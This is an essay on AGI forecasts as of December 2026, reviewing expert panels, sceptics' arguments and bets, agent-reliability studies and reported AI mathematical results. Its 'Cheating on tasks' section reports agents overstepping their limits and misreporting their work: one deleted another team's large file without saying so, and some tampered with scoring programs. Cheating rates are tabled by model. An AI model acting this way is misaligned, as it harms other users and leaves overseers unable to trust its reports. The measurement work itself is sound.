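*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the LEAP experts gave a chance of at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. Much of the disagreement was about whether to believe a company. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that a Millennium problem his team was working on with mathematicians, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, could be solved within 12 to 18 months. Panellists with high forecasts often cited this remark,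 while those with low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. The solution came from OpenAI, about two months after that period ended. Discounting the company's claim made the forecasts worse in this case, though it is usually sensible to discount what companies say about their own progress.

There were few clear signs of what was coming. In mid-May 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) describes Erdős's problems as a test for AI companies. But in August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the Millennium problems as out of reach. OpenAI's Astra model had failed to solve them, and no AI had solved anything in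 the two hardest categories of an Epoch AI benchmark. Noam Brown of OpenAI thought more computing power might change that.

Todd says his own figure was 7% because he did not expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly and thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues made a similar distinction between "grind" and "insight", and thought insight was much harder to predict. The autumn results suggest that the gap was smaller in mathematics than most people believed. A model can try a huge number of approaches to a problem, and combining existing methods may be enough to solve it without new insight.

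Mathematics also suits AI training unusually well, because computers can check proofs written in a formal language, much as they can test software. Forecasters who relied on how hard a problem is for people used the wrong measure, since some extremely hard problems have solutions that are easy to check.

One event can't prove a probability wrong, because a median of 2054 leaves room for much earlier dates. But people who knew AI well underestimated it on the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the open problems. Mathematicians noticed the change before the October results. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

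### Why the panels still say 2050

LEAP's 2050 forecast is for a milestone far more demanding than any benchmark. A single commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that did this in law, accounting, programming and research but failed in one minor occupation would not count. The date is therefore a forecast of when AI will meet the standard in the last occupation, which may be long after it does so in the typical one.

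The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists. If they are slow to accept it, the official date will be later than the real one.

The 2050 figure applies only if it happens this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. If it did, there was a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. This puts the overall median around 2057, though the 20% chance by 2039 is still significant. These overall figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

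Ordinary people also distinguish between impressive results and whole jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic's staff were far more likely to expect each of these, but more of them also expected the discovery (91%) than expected AI to be able to do that much of their work (over half).

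This distinction is reasonable because a job contains many tasks with vague instructions and no quick way to test the result, and models did poorly on such tasks in METR's November tests.

The experts' dates also seem to assume a sharp slowdown, which is much harder to defend. Their median forecast for the 80% horizon was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and did not reach eight hours until 2030. That is about 1.2 doublings, so the doubling time would have to lengthen from seven months to roughly three years. Without a slowdown, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Many panellists may not have compared their two answers, and METR's November results show growth getting faster.

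Most people also changed their minds slowly. LEAP asked the same panellists in summer 2025 and spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed. All of these answers, like the 2050 date, came before the autumn's mathematical results.

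### Too slow on benchmarks, too slow on everything?

The other questions only partly support the inference that people who underestimated progress on FrontierMath are also underestimating progress toward AGI. The misses were largest for benchmarks that a computer can score and smaller for the use of AI at work, where the forecast of 4% was close to the actual 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or growth by 2026, and people in the online survey overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

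Being right about the economy is weaker evidence for the later dates than it looks. Large economies rarely change much in 18 months, so anyone who predicted no change would have scored just as well. Employment also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI, while LEAP's milestone is mostly about what AI can do. AI could therefore meet the definition years before employment figures showed it, and a forecaster who was right about jobs in 2026 could still be decades too late about AGI.

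The most relevant evidence would come from forecasts of how well AI does ordinary professional work when the instructions are vague and experts judge the results. Few of the forecasts scored so far cover such work. METR's 80% time horizon comes closer than FrontierMath, but METR's tasks are still tidier than the work in most jobs.

Correcting the date for past errors doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which error is used. In spring 2026 the experts' date of 2050 was 24 years away. They expected horizons to double about every seven months, but METR later found a doubling every 3.6 months, and halving the wait accordingly gives 2038. Dividing the wait by 17, the apparent size of the error in mathematics, gives autumn 2027. The employment forecasts needed no correction, so using them leaves the date at 2050. The slowdown implied by the experts' own answers is a good reason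 to think 2050 is too late, but their record doesn't show by how much.

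## The sceptics' forecasts and bets

The experts' date of 2050 summarises hundreds of private judgements. A few sceptics have published arguments that change will be slow, or bet money on it. Most of them accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that people will soon be able to rely on it or that companies will soon reorganise around it.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most developed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities. They do not claim that AI will stop improving.

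They argue that AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products move at different speeds. A new method can appear within months, but reorganising a hospital or factory around it takes much longer. Slides by Narayanan on the World Bank's website list a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
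| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much AI helps people | Finishing the product; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

According to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, the gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness is especially large in safety-critical work, where regulation also slows adoption. AI has to learn many jobs by doing them, but nobody will let it do a dangerous job until it is reliable. Narayanan's example is the driverless car, which took decades.

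### What would count against the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for rapid progress in methods, so a high benchmark score does not count against this forecast. Nor do they treat disappointing results as support for it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. Their core thesis is that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, so people have many chances to shape its effects. They describe this as a "very weak claim", and almost no event could refute it.

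"Over decades" is a much stronger claim, and several observations would count against it:

- Hospitals or airlines let AI make dangerous decisions unsupervised soon after it becomes capable, without waiting for a safety record.
- AI sharply changes growth or employment across a large economy within a few years.
- Companies that keep people in control of AI lose out to companies that don't.
- AI that improves itself overcomes limits outside its own software, such as slow experiments or missing data.

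None of these had clearly happened by December 2026. Google put AI Overviews in front of two billion people within about a year, but people used AI for only about 6% of work tasks at the end of 2025, so access spread much faster than use. AI companies fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. In less than a year, OpenAI's researchers went from using agents occasionally to running several workdays of agent work per person. These companies both develop and adopt the technology, and most mistakes there do little harm.

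*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts the sceptics' points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption but argues that they use these points to understate AI's impact. The objection is strongest for AI research, because a system that sped up that research could have large effects before most other industries had adopted AI.

### The exception for self-improvement

Narayanan restated the forecast in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, where he told the audience, "We're not AI skeptics." In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, but he is not very worried about it. He thinks that jobs will change radically, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone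 out of work.

This forecast is weaker than the one he and Kapoor made in September 2025, when they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. By July 2026 he was treating self-improvement as a possible exception. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If one arrives and causes the discontinuity Narayanan has in mind, his current forecast will no longer apply, but it won't have been wrong. The two camps therefore disagree less about how fast hospitals adopt software than about whether self-improvement is near and how much it could change without the hospitals' cooperation.

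### Do better agents become more reliable?

Narayanan and Kapoor also co-wrote the Princeton study of AI agents, which measured the reliability gap. In it, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They also reworded every request five times, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time.

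Over 24 months of releases, ending with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. Most agents could handle broken tools, but many could still fail when someone rephrased a request. Their stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA some of the newest models became worse at identifying which of their attempts had failed. Recent agents broke fewer rules, and the most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

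Part of the flat trend may come from the consistency formula, (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that completes a task 10% of the time scores 0.64, the same as one that completes it 90% of the time, while an agent at 60% scores only 0.04. A model that improves from 10% to 60% is far more useful but looks much less consistent. This could help explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones. Another reason, Rabanser and colleagues suggest, is that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. If the formula is responsible, consistency scores should rise as success rates approach 100%.

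*SO-Arena* (2026) ranked 18 models separately on performance and on reliability, which includes keeping the same answer when the options are reordered. The two most reliable models ranked sixth and eighth on performance.

How much unreliability matters depends on whether a person checks the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant but is unacceptable when it works on its own. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers review the code.

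### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers tested much newer models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers kept a question only if it was simple to explain, needed no expertise and would make a failure look absurd. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each of the 136 original questions has three variations that change its wording, objects or layout, making 544 questions in total.

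The five best of 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. They got all four answers in a family right 85.8% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so 92.4% of the time. At the other extreme, one model almost always got at least one answer in a family right but got all four right less than a fifth of the time.

For the best models, the fall from 97% to 86% is close to what independent errors would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time has an 88.5% chance of being right four times in a row. For one that is right 98% of the time, the chance is 92.2%, which almost exactly matches the top score. The consistency score therefore mostly restates an error rate of 2–4%, but it is useful to anyone who needs the same job done right every time. Errors are probably rarer on everyday easy questions, because the test used questions that a recent model had already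 got wrong.

Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. *TuringSpace* (2026) found the same weakness in agents that had to solve interactive puzzles on a screen. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading the picture caused 57% of the failures, and none came from clicks that missed their intended target. One model straightened a crooked photo, checked it and submitted it as level when it was three degrees off.

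Simple text questions no longer separate people from models as clearly. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's team has since crossed out its claim that people beat every model it had tested.

### Cheating on tasks

An agent can also be unreliable by appearing to finish a task without doing it. The security company Gray Swan measures this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Tampering with the scoring program also counts as cheating. The table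 combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

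The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, even though the models come from the same period and use broadly similar technology. That is evidence against the view that language models are bound to be this unreliable. It also means a company can't assume that a new agent is honest because a rival's is.

Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, a company that ran 100 tasks like Gray Swan's would have a 55% chance of at least one case, if the tasks were independent. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. An agent that cheated in only one scenario out of 25 would be easier to supervise than one that cheated occasionally in all of them.

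### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave a forecast that fell between those of the two camps. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that agents would take about a decade to work well enough to employ like an intern or a member of staff. He said they could not yet remember what they were taught, understand images well enough or use a computer properly, but he thought all these problems were solvable.

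His argument drew on driverless cars. A system that works 90% of the time makes a good demonstration, but each further "nine" (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He recalled that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

This argument is compatible with METR's trend. Each extra nine per step makes feasible tasks about ten times as long, so if every nine takes the same amount of time, task length grows exponentially. At Tesla, a nine took 20 to 30 months. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows tenfold in 23 months, and one that doubles every 3.6 months does so in a year. A decade would bring about five nines at the slower rate and ten at the faster one, and the disagreement is about how many an employee's job needs.

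Karpathy changed his mind about programming within months. In early 2026 he wrote on X that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically had worked since, and that agents now wrote most of his code. This did not refute his ten-year forecast, which was for a more general worker, but one of the most valuable uses came much sooner than that forecast suggested. Some of his other complaints have held up better than others. The agents in *TuringSpace* controlled the screen accurately but still misread what was on it.

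### Marcus's ten tasks

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, made a bet for money with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

A panel of judges will decide the bet, which may take months. A task counts if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. Ten separate systems, each built for one task, would not count. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if he loses. At those odds, Brundage would need a better than 91% chance of winning to come out ahead on average. But both have promised to donate their own sums either way, so the outcome only determines who chooses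 the charities.

The table gives an estimate of where each task stood in December 2026, before any ruling by the judges.

| Task | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Arguable | Models handle plots well but misread images |
| Do the same for a new novel | Likely | Needs only text |
| Write short biographies without obvious hallucinations | Arguable | Search assistants still contradict some of their sources |
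| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Arguable | Agents in a survival game lost track of details |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Likely | Software can look up every case cited |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not yet | Agents have written a compiler, but from precise specifications |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not yet | No accepted example |
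| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not yet | No accepted example |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | Arguable | AI has solved famous problems in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into computer-checkable form | Likely | AI has produced formal proofs of major new results |

If the judges gave Brundage every "likely" and "arguable" task, he would have seven, one short of the eight he needs. The coding task is the most plausible eighth, since agents are improving fastest at programming, but "bug-free" is a strict requirement for a program of that size. The proof task is also stricter than it looks, because a later clarification requires success on 20 papers out of 20. A system would need to be about 96.6% reliable on each paper to have an even chance of passing.

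Marcus is therefore still the favourite, though 13 months is a long time at the current pace. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave him an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

### The offers to Musk and other dated claims

The Brundage bet grew out of offers that Elon Musk never accepted. In 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by then. Four of the tasks reappear in the later bet: the film, the novel, the code and the proofs. The fifth was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa joined Marcus, and the stake rose to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). By January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would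 do more than two of the five tasks before 2030, which would have won Musk the bet.

Marcus did better with his next offer. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's forecast "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge.

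In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that within a year AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics. Marcus dismissed this. But AI reached Olympiad gold that July, and OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, a month after Schmidt's deadline. Schmidt also predicted that AI would replace most programmers within that year, but it did not.

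The next table grades both sides by the same rule. A claim is marked right or wrong only if it had a deadline that has passed, and anything that happened after the deadline counts as not having happened.

| Claim | Deadline | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: AI will do at most two of five tasks | End of 2029 | Open, and looking poor |
| Marcus: AI will not be smarter than every individual human | End of 2025 | Right |
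| Marcus: no single system will do more than four of the ten tasks | End of 2025 | Probably right |
| Marcus: AI will not match the best graduate students in mathematics | April 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Marcus: AI will do fewer than eight of the ten tasks | End of 2027 | Open, and looking good |
| Karpathy: agents need a decade to work like employees | About 2035 | Open |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI transforms the economy over decades | None | Can't be graded yet |

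Marcus's two clear successes were predictions that something spectacular would not happen within about a year. Such predictions, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, are easy to get right, although Musk got one wrong.

The rule heavily penalises optimists who were nearly right. Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score was 0.36. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came only nine months after his deadline, so he was much closer than the researchers whose median forecast was 2054.

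Some of Marcus's best-known statements have no deadline. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which nothing in the next four years supported. Fortune's list of his articles, *Gary Marcus*, includes one from February 2025 arguing that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI, and one from April 2026 on why AI won't take people's jobs "(yet)". Both claims can stay true through almost any amount of progress, because companies no longer rely on scaling alone and "yet" could mean any length of time.

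### What a sceptic can still believe

The philosopher Dan Williams is a sceptic who directs most of his criticism at other sceptics. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the optimists' view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will soon lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very quickly. He argues that the best objections apply to the speed and scale of these changes, not to the direction in which AI is heading.

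He thinks responsible sceptics have to stop calling AI "fancy auto-complete", denying that it can do things it already does, and predicting that progress will soon stall. This has been hard to dispute since November 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Others have verified the proof, and Claude could not have memorised it, because no proof was known. Armstrong and colleagues had chosen the same problem in 2014 to illustrate the kind of insight whose timing nobody can predict. A sceptic can still point out that a mathematician was involved, and that a proof is unusually easy to check.

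Williams's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. Superforecasters who reasoned similarly badly underestimated how well AI would do at the Olympiad. The argument applies better to the economy, where thousands of companies, regulators and courts would all have to change quickly, than to a test that one model can pass.

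A 2021 forecast supports that distinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario that year of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams cites it as a success for the optimists. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it was "eerily accurate" about the technology, but say its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

A sceptic in December 2026 can therefore reasonably expect slow adoption where errors have serious consequences, and can doubt that agents are ready for work that is hard to check. The belief that models will remain unable to do difficult intellectual work is much harder to defend. Williams also says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive, so sceptics have to plan for the possibility that the optimists are right. Planning would be easier if sceptics gave probabilities. "Over decades"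 could mean a 2% or a 30% chance of an upheaval by 2030, and a government would need to prepare very differently for each.
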